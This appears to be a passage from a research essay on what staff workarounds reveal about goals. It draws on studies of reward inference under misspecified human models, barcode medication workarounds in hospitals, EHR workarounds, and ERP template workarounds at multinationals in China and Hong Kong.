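All these assumptions are at best approximately true, so it matters how much a small error in them affects the conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2024) worked this out for the standard models in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If people are noisily rational, a researcher can learn from their behavior how their goal ranks every possible course of action in the setting where they were observed, even if the researcher is wrong about their reliability, β. To learn only which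 course of action is best, it is enough that people take the best action more often than any other and take every action sometimes.

To infer goals from behavior, a researcher needs an accurate model of what people think their actions will lead to. Imagine a nurse who believes that each override sends the pharmacist a message to check the dose, when in fact it sends nothing. A researcher who assumes she understands the software would conclude that she doesn't care about a second check, when she thought she was requesting one. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight error of this kind can lead the researcher to infer a badly wrong goal. The same is true of errors about how heavily people discount the future.

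A goal learned in one setting can provably lead to the wrong behavior in another, even if the two settings differ only slightly. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use workarounds to guide a redesign, because a redesign is meant to change what happens when staff act. Several goals may explain the workarounds under the old software equally well but imply different behavior under the new software.

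These theorems are about what a researcher can guarantee, so they don't show that small errors usually cause large ones. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also constructs small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors, but it identifies reasonable assumptions under which the error in the inferred goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Under those assumptions, better models of people would lead to better inferences.

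The simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that when an observer infers what a person wants from their behavior, a wrong model of the person's irrationality does more harm than the irrationality itself. Irrationality sometimes improved inference when the observer knew what form it took, but inference was much worse when the observer assumed noisy rationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away to notice, and the observer concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

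### Misjudging the options

An observer can also be wrong about what the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot assumes she also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts, so it infers that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

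Freedman and colleagues tested the effects of such mistakes on four small grid maps with lava and a target. A simulated person chose the best route from one list, and a robot interpreted the choice using a different list. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct list. The table gives the average regret over 24 runs for each kind of mistake.

| Where the best route appears | How the robot's list differs from the person's | Average regret |
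|---|---|---|
| On both lists | It leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| On both lists | It adds options the person did not have | −0.04 |
| On both lists | It does both | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | It adds options the person did not have | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | It does both | 2.06 |

The typical mistake was harmless, and median regret was zero in every row. The average in the last row is large because a few runs had very high regret, up to 24.7. In the worst cases, the person chose the better of two bad routes, but that route was the worst on the robot's list. The robot therefore concluded that the person wanted a long walk through a lot of lava, when they wanted the opposite.

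The lists in these runs were random, which is unrealistic. In another test, the person considered only routes that ended at the target, as people might if they took "goal" to mean the endpoint. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and this small error led it to learn a badly wrong objective.

Staff who had no permitted way to comply fit the last two rows, because the option the observer considers best was not available to them. The employees who entered five dollars for a free item could not enter zero. An auditor who thought they could might suspect them of inflating the company's costs.

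The inference can also reverse in the nurse example. Suppose the wristband is missing, the printer is broken, and the patient is sedated and has no photograph in the chart. The nurse can only hold the dose or give it unchecked, and holds it. A researcher who doesn't know this assumes the original three options: reprinting the band, checking the name and chart, or skipping the dose. The table compares the two interpretations, starting from equal probabilities. The invented utilities for giving the drug unchecked are 0 under H1, −2 under H2 because of the danger, and 2 under H3.

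| Objective | Probability with the assumed options | Probability with the real options |
|---|---|---|
| H1: recorded scan | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| H2: right patient, on time | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| H3: less effort | 0.55 | 0.16 |

With the wrong list, the nurse appears to be avoiding work, and concern for the patient is the least likely motive, when the right list would make it the most likely. More data from the log would not correct the mistake if the log records only that the nurse skipped the dose.

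Freedman and colleagues suggest that an observer who is unsure what options people had should assume a long list, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. For workarounds, that advice works only if the list includes the bad options the staff actually faced. Adding ways to comply that didn't exist would make the staff look worse.

### Testing for mistakes without knowing the preferences

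Economists can test whether someone's choices make sense under any plausible preferences, without first deciding which ones the person has. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) applies this test to New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A judge must predict whether each defendant would fail to appear in court. The test allows for the judge knowing things that are not in the data, and for any relative weighting of the harms of a missed court date and needless detention.

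The test asks whether any combination of preferences, private information and accurate beliefs could explain the judge's decisions. Beliefs count as accurate if they match the true rates at which defendants with the same recorded characteristics fail to appear. The researcher first compares only defendants who share the characteristics that might affect the judge's preferences, such as race. Among them, the decisions have to satisfy this condition:

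highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit on the failure rate in any detained group

The groups differ in characteristics that should affect only the judge's prediction, such as earlier missed court dates. Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have missed several dates, and 40 percent of them fail to appear. The same judge detains some defendants with clean records, of whom at most 30 percent would have failed to appear. The judge could have detained more of the first group and fewer of the second, which would have led to fewer failures to appear with the same number of people in jail, so no trade-off between the two harms justifies the actual decisions.

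Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges responded too little to the difference between very low-risk and very high-risk defendants.

The test needs two things besides records of the decisions. First, the researcher has to assume that some recorded characteristics affect the judge's predictions but not the judge's preferences. Otherwise, a sufficiently complicated set of preferences could explain almost any decisions. Second, the researcher needs a limit on what the detained defendants would have done if released, since nobody observes it. Without that limit, one could always suppose that the judge had perfect private information. New York assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges released provide evidence about those whom stricter judges detained. A judge who fails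 the test may have made mistakes, or the researcher may have been wrong about which characteristics affect preferences.

A hospital could try the same test on doctors who override drug alerts. It can see whether the drug harmed the patient only when the doctor overrides the alert, because a doctor who accepts the alert cancels the order. The hospital would also need many decisions by each doctor, records of the outcomes, and something close to random assignment of patients. Few collections of workarounds meet these requirements, and a clerk's private spreadsheet meets none.

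If a doctor's overrides fail the test, even unusual aims combined with private knowledge could not explain them, which would be useful evidence against attributing them to an omitted aim. We would learn much less about the objective from a pass, because many different preferences can pass.

### The nurse's next patient

A simpler way to separate two explanations is to see what the same person does when compliance is easy. After the nurse identified the first patient by name and chart, concern for the patient (H2) and saving effort (H3) were equally probable explanations. The next patient has a readable wristband, and the nurse is in no hurry. Inability can no longer explain a skipped scan, and the nurse can record a scan and still give the dose on time.

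The nurse can scan the band or bypass the scan, and chooses to scan. Under H1 and H2, scanning has a utility of 2 and bypassing has a utility of 0. Under H3, these values are reversed, because scanning still takes a little effort.

| Objective | Probability before | Probability of scanning | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: recorded scan | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| H2: right patient, on time | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
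| H3: less effort | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The final probabilities again come from Bayes' rule with unrounded values. If the nurse had bypassed the readable band, the probability of H3 would have risen to 0.86.

Both H1 and H2 predict the scan, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. The evidence against H1 comes from the first patient, when the nurse went ahead without a recorded scan. Both observations are needed, because seeing staff comply when it is easy helps us interpret their deviation when complying is hard.

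Compliance is evidence of what a worker wants only if the worker would gain something by not complying. If the software makes a nurse choose a reason from a long menu before bypassing a scan, scanning is the quickest option, so a nurse who wants to save effort will scan too. That nurse will also scan if a supervisor is standing nearby. A hospital could use its logs to check what each nurse does at quiet times when the wristbands are readable, but someone would have to be on the ward to see whether the nurse scanned the patient's wristband or a copy.

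## Observation of hospital staff

Several research groups have spent months on hospital wards, watching how nurses and doctors use hospital software and asking why they work around it. Observers can see which options staff had and what happened at the bedside, which the software often does not record. Motives are harder to observe, and most of what these studies report about them comes from what staff said or what the researchers inferred.

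### Fifteen workarounds and 31 causes

Koppel and colleagues combined five methods at a 470-bed academic hospital in the Midwest and a group of four hospitals on the East Coast. They carried out 62 structured observations of nurses giving drugs, shadowed 31 nurses, and interviewed 29 nurses along with pharmacists, nursing leaders and IT directors. They also attended staff meetings about the barcode system and reviewed a month of override logs. At the Midwestern hospital, a team of nurses, pharmacists, engineers and others mapped the whole process of giving drugs and listed 202 ways it could fail, 92 of them involving the barcode system. Each method alone would have found only some of the workarounds. The researchers checked hospital policies before they counted a practice as a workaround.

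Researchers who observed hospital staff using barcode scanners to give drugs found 15 kinds of workaround. In seven, staff skipped a step, for example by giving a drug without scanning the patient, or by having a second nurse confirm a high-risk drug without looking at it. In one, staff did the steps in the wrong order, as when a nurse recorded a dose before the patient had swallowed it. In the other seven, staff changed or added a step. For example, nurses scanned copies of patients' barcodes, muted the alarms, or took the scanner into a room and left its computer in the hallway, where they could not see a warning.

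The 31 probable causes are mostly mundane. Twelve concern the organization, eleven the technology, three the task, three the surroundings and two the patient. Some drug barcodes would not scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding nurses to scan the barcode. Batteries died, and computer carts were too big for patients' rooms or had to stay plugged into an outlet in the hall. A pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only the barcode of a 40-milligram one.

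Causes and workarounds do not correspond one to one. Koppel and colleagues linked giving a drug without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes, and slow or difficult scanning procedures to 14 of the 15 workarounds. Knowing only that a nurse gave an unscanned drug therefore leaves 19 possible causes, and many of them, such as a broken scanner, are unrelated to what the nurse or the hospital wants.

Later studies describe similar obstacles. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries. All reported barriers to using the systems as intended, and eight reported workarounds in response. Most barriers were practical, but one was that the system did not always fit good nursing practice.

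### From block to aim

Two of the workarounds on Koppel and colleagues' list show how far one can get from a block to an aim.

One workaround involves morphine, which a hospital stocks in 10-milligram syringes although a typical dose is much smaller. When a doctor orders 4 milligrams and the nurse scans the syringe, the software prepares to record the full 10 milligrams. The nurse has to take extra steps to enter the smaller amount and give a reason. Some nurses give 4 milligrams and leave the record at 10.

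The patient gets the right dose and the record is wrong, so the nurse evidently cared more about the dose than about the record. But this is weak evidence of a conscientious aim, because almost any nurse would avoid giving too much morphine, including one who mainly wanted to save effort. It is better evidence that the nurse thought an accurate record was not worth the extra steps. We can't conclude that the hospital cares little about its records, because the block came from a decision about which syringes to stock, and whoever made it may never have thought about the software. Tracing the workaround to its cause identifies a problem the hospital could fix by stocking smaller syringes, but reveals little about the hospital's aims.

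In the other case, the patient is asleep. The nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband, but it may be under the blankets, and scanning it may wake the patient. The drug goes in through an intravenous line, so the patient doesn't need to be awake, and the nurse gives it without scanning. Koppel and colleagues suggest that staff may see the rule as inappropriate in such a case, and they report that some nurses muted the alarms because they worried about disturbing patients. The scanning rule doesn't account for sleep, so letting patients sleep is a good candidate for an omitted aim.

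Letting the patient sleep is also less work for the nurse. Koppel and colleagues cataloged kinds of workaround but did not compare what each nurse did with sleeping and waking patients. That comparison might have separated concern for the patient's sleep from the wish to save work.

Written procedures also give clues to what a hospital wants. Van der Veen and colleagues listed the instructions that four Dutch hospitals gave for a patient who was asleep or away. Two hospitals told nurses to hold the drug and make a note, and one had no instruction. The fourth told nurses to leave the drug at the bedside, register it as given, and check at two in the morning. Koppel and colleagues count recording a dose before the patient takes it as a workaround, but this hospital required it. The procedure doesn't show whether the hospital wanted patients to sleep or wanted the round to keep moving, but it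 is still evidence about the organization itself, since someone with authority presumably approved it.

### When workarounds are most common

The Dutch team then measured how often nurses departed from these procedures. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) analyzed 5,793 drug administrations by 272 nurses to 1,230 patients between 2014 and 2016. Three pharmacy students accompanied the nurses on their rounds. The team introduced the students as monitors of the ward's medication distribution system, so the nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the students were recording. After each round, the students checked their notes against the local procedures.

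Nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 of the administrations, or 62.7 percent. Procedural workarounds, such as scanning nothing, made up 36 percent of these cases. Another 28 percent concerned patient scanning, for example when the patient had no wristband.

The table shows the conditions under which workarounds were significantly more common, after adjustment for the other factors in the analysis. The odds of a workaround are the number of administrations with one divided by the number without, and an odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another.

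| Condition | Compared with | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more patients per nurse | Five or fewer | 5.61 | 2.90–10.83 |
| Round at 6–10 p.m. | 6–10 a.m. | 3.60 | 2.11–6.14 |
| Round at 2–6 p.m. | 6–10 a.m. | 1.60 | 1.05–2.45 |
| Monday | Sunday | 2.59 | 1.51–4.44 |
| Saturday | Sunday | 2.24 | 1.31–3.84 |
| Wednesday | Sunday | 1.92 | 1.20–3.07 |
| Infrequently used classes of drug | Digestive and metabolic drugs | 1.49 | 1.05–2.11 |
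| Drug not given by mouth | Drug given by mouth | 1.28 | 1.05–1.57 |

Before statistical adjustment, nurses used workarounds in 85 percent of medication administrations when there were six or more patients per nurse, and in 45 percent when there were five or fewer.

The time nurses have for scanning changes between morning and evening, but what they want for their patients presumably changes little. Much of the variation in the study therefore seems to come from how hard it is to comply. Hospitals that treated every extra workaround on a busy shift as disagreement with the scanning rule would mistake a staffing problem for a difference over aims. The many workarounds that remained on quiet shifts are more informative, although a missing wristband makes scanning impossible on any shift.

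The effect of workload is probably less certain than the odds ratio suggests. The average number of patients per nurse ranged from four in one hospital to seven in another, but the hospitals also differed in software and procedures. Some of the apparent effect may come from these other differences, including how much each hospital's rules required.

Nurses with more than two years' experience used workarounds about as often as newer ones, which is some evidence against ignorance as the main explanation. The share of drugs with barcodes had no clear effect either. But that was essentially a comparison between two types of hospital, with only four hospitals in all, and the confidence interval runs from about half the odds of a workaround to three times the odds, so it would be wrong to conclude that missing barcodes don't matter.

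### The reasons staff give

Blijleven (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, studied 31 physicians, 13 nurses and 3 clerks in pediatrics, gynecology and internal medicine at a large Dutch university hospital that had adopted a new EHR in 2015. A camera facing the computer screen recorded about 200 hours, and follow-up interviews covered the workarounds that observers had seen.

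The result was a list of 15 reasons for workarounds, from not knowing how to use a function to copying a colleague. The table matches four of the cases to the competing explanations of a workaround: inability, a missing fact, an omitted aim and private interest.

| What staff did | Their reason | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Retyped patient data into a letter | The physician did not know how to make the software fill it in | Inability |
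| Ordered 2.5 mg of prednisone and typed the real dose, 3.75 mg, in text fields | The software offered only 2.5 or 5 mg, but the physician knew that patients could break a tablet in half | Missing fact |
| Made notes on paper during a visit and typed them in afterwards | Clinicians wanted to give their attention to the patient, not the screen | Omitted aim |
| Did not renew a do-not-resuscitate order each time a patient was readmitted | Clinicians considered weekly renewal a waste of time | Private interest, or a wish to spend the time on other patients |

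The paper notes are the best evidence of an omitted aim because they made more work for the clinicians who used them. Someone who wanted to save effort would have typed during the visit. But the extra work doesn't rule out inability. One physician took notes on paper because she could not examine a patient and type at the same time, even though she said it at least doubled the work of keeping records. Her behavior would have looked much the same to an observer as that of the other clinicians, so the observer would have needed the interviews to learn that her reason was different.

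The observations began about half a year after staff started using the EHR and continued for more than a year. Workarounds that came from not knowing the system were by far the most common in the first months, then became rarer as staff learned. Other reasons, such as wanting to enter more specific data, became more prominent. A hospital that wants to know what its software leaves out should therefore give more weight to workarounds that continue after staff have learned the system.

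Counting the people who use a workaround is less helpful, because workarounds spread. Physicians in several departments wanted to add comments to their patient lists, but the software had no field for this. One of them heard from a colleague about a hidden text field that the vendor had built for the neonatal intensive care unit. She told others about it, and colleagues in other departments quickly started using it.

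### Help for one patient and harm to another

The physicians' comments annoyed the neonatal staff, who complained that other departments were polluting their patient records. Many workarounds create problems for other people, which may include harm to patients. In the Dutch barcode study, van der Veen and colleagues found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95 percent confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

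This does not show that the workarounds caused the errors. In 78 percent of the errors, the patient never got a prescribed drug. A nurse who ignores the scanner could overlook a drug that the screen would have listed, but a rushed nurse might both skip scans and forget drugs. In its protocol, the team proposed to adjust for the hospital, ward type, day, time of the round, number of drugs, and type and route of drug, but not for the number of patients per nurse, which turned out to be the strongest predictor of workarounds. The students were supposed to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to.

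An act meant to help a patient could still harm one, most simply by removing a check. At the four East Coast hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, 23,828 alerts in one year, or nearly four per 1,000 scans, apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient instead of going ahead. If skipped scans are similar to the others, a nurse would miss about one such mismatch for every 250 scans skipped, and might never learn of it. Nurses could reasonably conclude from experience that skipping a scan is safe. A researcher who assumes that nurses know the true risk would then underestimate how much they care about mix-ups.

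A workaround can also mislead the next person who uses the record. To make sure colleagues noticed important facts about a patient, staff at Blijleven's hospital typed them into a field meant for discharge criteria, which appeared as soon as anyone opened the record. When a colleague later entered the actual discharge criteria, the facts disappeared. Skipping the renewal of do-not-resuscitate orders carried a different risk. The hospital required clinicians to renew them at every readmission, mainly because patients may change their minds without saying so. A clinician who skips the renewal to save time misses a chance to ask whether the patient still wants the order.

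The outcome of a workaround, good or harmful, is therefore poor evidence of whether the person's aim was good, careless or selfish. We need to know what the person expected to happen and what else they could have done. The physician who typed the prednisone dose as text was "one hundred percent sure" that one of his patients would suffer a medication error sooner or later, because a colleague would read only the official dose. But if he had followed the menu without adding a note, the patient would have had the wrong dose straight away, so his choice need not show indifference to safety.

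Clinicians' aims can also differ predictably from the hospital's. Clinicians can see how a workaround affects the patient in front of them, but they rarely see how it affects the colleague on the next shift or a patient who comes in next month. The hospital is responsible for all of them. If we infer its aims from workarounds alone, we are likely to overestimate how much it values what staff notice at the bedside and underestimate how much it values accurate records, which mostly help people elsewhere.

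Van der Veen and colleagues cite qualitative research on electronic prescribing in English hospitals that found a similar trade-off, in which workarounds could improve efficiency but also create new risks. The downward spirals of missing and wrong data that van Offenbeek described can also worsen the misfit between the software and the work, because staff have less reason to rely on a record they know is incomplete. A researcher who arrives after this has begun may find staff working around a problem that earlier workarounds helped to create.

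### Prevent, redesign, adopt or ignore

Iris Beerepoot and Inge van de Weerd, who study information systems in healthcare, distinguish four ways to respond to a workaround. A hospital can prevent it, redesign the system or process so that staff no longer need it, adopt it as the official way of working, or ignore it.

The choice depends on whether the workaround serves a need that the hospital recognizes, whom it puts at risk, and whether the block has a purpose. Here is how the scheme might apply to practices at Blijleven's hospital:

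| Response | When it makes sense | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The block protects someone, and the workaround defeats it | Leaving do-not-resuscitate orders unrenewed |
| Redesign | The need is legitimate, but the workaround is risky | Typing the real dose of prednisone in a text field |
| Adopt | The workaround serves the hospital's aims at least as well as the official procedure | Preparing notes and draft orders before a visit to leave more time for the patient |
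| Ignore | The effects are minor and fall mainly on the person who uses it | Correcting the font in automatically generated letters |

Koppel and colleagues warn that repeating rules or adding new ones may not reduce workarounds, and argue that following a policy should nearly always be easier than getting around it. For the do-not-resuscitate orders, this could mean replacing the full renewal with a short prompt to ask whether the patient's wishes have changed. This change would keep the purpose of the block.

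Before redesigning something, the hospital has to find out where the block came from. The hospital had deliberately based its list of prednisone doses on what its pharmacy had in stock, but the problem looked like a technical limit, and the physician complained that the software did not allow for breaking tablets. A request to the software vendor would have gone to the wrong place.

Blijleven's hospital used teams of physicians, nurses, quality staff and software developers to decide how to handle workarounds. They dealt first with workarounds that affected patients or could make care less safe. If a workaround affected patients and could make care safer, they kept it and, where possible, made it part of normal practice.

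A hospital can't learn from any of this what its aims should be. The staff who decide whether to prevent or adopt a workaround need some idea of what the hospital wants, and they may disagree about it. For an outside researcher, though, their decision can be better evidence of the hospital's intended objective than the workaround was, because they have authority to act for the hospital. Managers who examine a workaround and make it official have probably accepted the aim behind it, while managers who go to some trouble to stop it probably value whatever stopping it protects.

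Managers' inaction is harder to interpret, because they may approve of a workaround, lack the money to fix its cause, or not know about it. They are less likely to have been unaware of the barcode workarounds, since Koppel and colleagues found that hospital committees routinely discussed them and that vendors knew of many.

### Limits of watching and asking

Almost everyone in these studies knew that someone was watching. Koppel and colleagues note that this should have made nurses follow the rules more closely, so the researchers probably saw fewer workarounds than usual. Being watched also makes compliance less informative. The Dutch team's disguise could reduce this problem but not remove it. Observers can also miss a workaround that has become normal. Koppel and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals may have turned some workarounds into official "best practices", which their study would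 not have captured.

Asking staff for their reasons introduces other problems. Debono and colleagues found that loyalty to colleagues and a wish to appear competent both influenced nurses' workarounds, and a nurse might not mention either to a researcher. Few of the studies they reviewed examined how nurses themselves understood or justified their workarounds. In one unusual study, nurses recorded what they were doing and thinking as they gave drugs, which should leave less time to think of a more respectable reason. Blijleven's team told participants that the project was a chance to improve the EHR and that it was observing the software, not them. This probably put people at ease, but it may also have encouraged them to blame the software. Staff can also be sincere but wrong about what is blocking them, as the physician was about the prednisone menu.

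The studies that asked about reasons also had small samples. Blijleven's 47 participants worked at one hospital, and the team found them through two directors and other participants' suggestions, continuing until the researchers agreed they were learning nothing new. This is a sensible way to collect different kinds of reasons, but it doesn't show how common each one is among hospital staff. The Dutch barcode study could estimate how often workarounds occurred in its four hospitals, but it did not interview the nurses about why they used them.

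Researchers also have to decide what a person was trying to do. Nearly all the clinicians in Blijleven's study copied text from old progress notes into new ones. Earlier researchers had classified the same habit as a way to save time, but Blijleven classified it as a usability problem, because clinicians found the standard template confusing and badly matched to their work. A hospital that accepted the first explanation might look for a faster way to enter notes, while one that accepted the second would rearrange the template. Two people independently coded a quarter of the transcripts, with a reliability score of 0.72. Both had trained on the same list of reasons, so their agreement shows that they applied the list fairly consistently. It doesn't show whether the clinicians would have recognized those reasons as their own.

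## Case studies of ERP and shadow systems

The people who choose a hospital's software usually work for the same hospital as the nurses who use it. With ERP software, a company's headquarters often picks one system for offices in many countries, and staff in one of those offices find that it doesn't suit the local laws, suppliers or buildings. The staff work around it and headquarters receives figures it can't fully interpret, but both can say they are serving the company.

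### A French template in China

*ERP Global Template and Organizational Informal Structures* (Malaurent and Avison, 2011) describes a French energy company with 70,000 employees in more than 40 countries. Its Chinese businesses included joint ventures in which it held 51 percent and China's largest electricity distributor held 49 percent. In 2006 the company began installing SAP, an ERP system, at two subsidiaries near Shanghai. Headquarters had designed a template of standard screens, codes and procedures for every site. Consultants from headquarters usually spent two weeks at a site and then supervised the project from France through daily conference calls.

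The local IT team adopted the template almost unchanged because the consultants had stressed that every modification would add work and complicate later upgrades. Few employees attended the training. Once the system was running, a finance user complained that entering a new customer took at least twice as long as before, and that fields needed to calculate Chinese tax were missing. Another said that the headquarters team had been unable to answer most questions about local requirements.

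Without any manager's instruction, experienced users began to train their colleagues at lunchtime and after work. They also set up a mailing list and a database of tips, some of which were workarounds. *Learning from Workaround Practices* (Malaurent and Karanasios, 2020), a four-year study of a French multinational's Chinese subsidiaries, also found that users developed workarounds collectively and that these became unofficial local rules. A practice that colleagues have discussed and adopted is less likely to be one person's shortcut, although a whole department can want less work.

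Meanwhile, the subsidiary won the multinational's prize for the best ERP implementation of 2006. Malaurent and Avison could not establish all the criteria, but they are sure the criteria included the project's length, which was 11 months, and how little it had changed the template. The prize is good evidence that headquarters valued a quick, standard installation, but it does little to show that headquarters would have been content for staff to enter the same data twice.

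### Data, process and parallel-system adjustments

Malaurent and Avison divide the workarounds into three types:

| Type | Problem with the template | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| **Data adjustment** | Its code for miscellaneous expenses did not show local managers what the money was for | Accountants invented five sub-categories |
| **Process adjustment** | Its procedure for bids did not suit the sales department | Sales staff rebuilt the procedure using empty fields on the screens |
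| **Parallel system** | It lacked fields for Chinese tax | Finance staff kept the old software running and entered data in both systems |

The parallel tax system is the easiest to explain. The Chinese tax bureau refused to allow any delay, so the subsidiary had to produce its reports on time. Entering everything twice was more work, so the motive can't have been to save effort. The finance manager, who also had to promote the new software, asked for the double entry and called the result "a real mess". The workaround was needed because the template's designers had left out a Chinese tax requirement. It reveals little about any conflict of aims, since headquarters presumably wanted its subsidiary to obey Chinese tax law too.

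The expense categories are better evidence of a local aim. They show how the subsidiary's managers wanted spending broken down, and nothing suggests that anyone in France wanted the same breakdown.

Another data adjustment could involve a real conflict. The template did not let staff change the payment terms after they had entered a purchase order. A finance user found this awkward, because buyers did not always know the terms when they placed the order, and the terms could change with the supplier relationship. Staff therefore recorded the terms in a field that the template left empty. But the lock can also be a safeguard, since it stops a buyer from quietly giving a favored supplier a better deal after the order is entered. To interpret this workaround, we would need to know whether headquarters chose the lock for that reason or just kept SAP's default setting.

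### Whose objective?

Headquarters had good reasons to want uniformity. ESSEC Knowledge's *For Multinationals, Processes Shouldn’t be One-Size-Fits-All*, an article from the business school where Malaurent and Avison worked, explains that multinationals depend on reliable information about their global performance, which differences between sites easily obscure. If each subsidiary invents its own expense codes, an accountant in Paris can't compare their expenses. According to *From an apparent failure to a success story* (2015), the Chinese workarounds made the system usable but reduced transparency for headquarters, and the information it received seemed potentially misleading. From this point of view, the template shows what the company wants, and the workarounds show only what the subsidiary wants.

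Malaurent and Avison (2016), in *Reconciling global and local needs*, report that local staff considered the workarounds necessary to deal with Chinese legislation and cultural practices, while headquarters thought they wasted much of the benefit of global standards. The subsidiary could argue that the company had come to China to build electricity infrastructure, and that uniform software was only a means to run the business. If so, the workarounds served the company's objective better than the template did.

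Both readings have weaknesses. The headquarters consultants could not answer basic questions about local requirements, so by the logic of inverse reward design, the template is poor evidence of what headquarters would have wanted in China if it had known more. The other reading relies on the term "cultural practices", which could cover anything from a supplier's firm expectations to an office's old habits.

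The evidence also comes mostly from the subsidiary. For the 2011 study, Malaurent and Avison interviewed 11 local managers and users. One of them had worked for the joint venture as an internal SAP consultant, which gave him good access but also ties to the people he was studying. They conclude that the users satisfied both local needs and the multinational's expectations, but they needed testimony from headquarters to support the claim about the multinational. Their theoretical framework, activity theory, doesn't settle the matter either. It analyzes work as a group of people pursuing a shared object using tools and rules, and the researchers took the users' object to be adapting the ERP system to China. That describes what the users were doing, but leaves open whether they were doing it for the company, their department or themselves.

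Both readings also largely leave out the Chinese partner, which owned almost half of the joint venture. It might have cared a great deal about local reports and very little about whether Paris could compare them with those from other countries.

Several kinds of evidence could help to decide between the two readings:

| Evidence | Favors headquarters' reading if | Favors the subsidiary's reading if |
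|---|---|---|
| Records of how the template was designed | The designers knew about the local practice and chose to block it | Nobody had considered it |
| Behavior where the template suits local work | Staff avoid it there too | Staff follow it |
| Figures that only headquarters uses | Staff let them become inaccurate | Staff take trouble to keep them correct |
| Headquarters' response once it knows the reasons | It stops the practice and accepts the local cost | It adopts the practice or pays for an official equivalent |

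### The action research project

The last kind of evidence comes from explaining the workarounds to headquarters and seeing what it decides. Malaurent and Avison spent 12 months on such a project, using action research, in which researchers help an organization change something and study the results. They analyzed each workaround with activity theory and worked out a solution with business process management, a set of methods for redesigning procedures. The paper describes solutions for examples of all three types. *From an apparent failure to a success story* describes how a project team examined each workaround and decided whether to formalize or prevent it. Managers, users and the researchers all considered the 12-month project a success.

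A decision made this way is better evidence of the intended objective than the template was, because the people making it have learned things the template's designers did not know. For the tax problem, an official solution would have to satisfy the tax bureau without making staff enter everything twice, and headquarters would have little apparent reason to object. The expense codes are a harder test. If headquarters let the subsidiary keep them provided each one matched a standard code, we could infer that it wanted comparable totals and didn't mind how local managers broke them down.

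The project may also have changed what headquarters wanted. Staff in Paris may have had no opinion about how a Chinese subsidiary classifies its expenses until the project team asked them. The researchers who judged the project successful had also designed its solutions.

Few studies test a solution. The textbook chapter *Workarounds in enterprise systems* notes that several papers propose remedies only after the fieldwork has ended, so the remedies go untested. It adds that knowledge of an ERP system is divided among the main users, who know what the organization requires, the IT department, which knows the existing technology, and the vendor, which knows what the package can do. Each finds it difficult to pass this knowledge on, so a manager who rejects a workaround may not know that the software could have met the same need officially.

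### A warehouse in Hong Kong

In the Chinese case, headquarters seems not to have known about many of the local requirements. *Adopted Globally but Unusable Locally* (Davison, Wong and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that heard the objections and went ahead anyway. Scatex, a European home-textiles retailer, decided in 2010 that every site would use Microsoft's Navision. Its Hong Kong office argued for years that the software did not suit local conditions, but the global project team rejected the argument, and Navision replaced the old system in November 2016.

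Navision is designed for staff to take an item out of stock and set it aside as soon as a customer buys it for delivery. In Hong Kong, four stores share one warehouse, which has no room for set-aside items, and outside contractors deliver to some remote areas only once a week. Staff therefore leave most items in place until the night before delivery. The store's database records the sale at once, but the warehouse's database still lists the item as in stock, sometimes for days.

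When a typhoon stops deliveries, staff have to reschedule every order in Navision individually. A coordinator who handled 600 to 700 orders a day said rescheduling took two or three hours in the old system but would take more than three days in Navision. Staff export the data to Excel instead, where they also work out how many vans they need, where each should go and how much to pay the drivers. They share the files openly. One employee said the boss had told them not to use workarounds, but they ignored this because they wanted to get the job done. A later paper based on 31 interviews, *The coordination of workarounds* (Davison, Wong and colleagues, 2021), found that staff had to coordinate with each other to keep the workarounds going.

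We can't infer much about motives from the use of Excel for rescheduling. If a day's orders take three days to process, nobody can comply and keep up, so a conscientious coordinator and a lazy one would both use the spreadsheet. Staff also kept using Navision for sales, replenishment and accounting, which supplied the data headquarters needed, and this is better evidence of their motives. Davison and colleagues conclude from their map of the work that the Excel files seem to support headquarters' needs as well as local ones.

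But Navision also worked reasonably well for these tasks, so convenience could explain the pattern. A better test would be a tedious task that matters mainly to people elsewhere. Recording shipments comes close. Navision can't import a list, so staff have to enter 1,000 items one at a time, and the researchers' map indicates that they did record arrivals in Navision. But the warehouse also needs an accurate stock record, so staff may not have done this out of concern for headquarters.

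Davison and colleagues also argue that Scatex is proud of its focus on customers, so staff can reasonably put customers before the rule about software. Most companies say that customers come first, but few say how much financial control they would give up for a faster delivery. The researchers interviewed 29 of the warehouse's 199 employees for the earlier paper but could not interview anyone at headquarters. They do not know whether the global team rejected the objections because it misunderstood Hong Kong's lack of space, or because it understood the problem and decided that one worldwide system was worth the trouble.

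### Control as an intended objective

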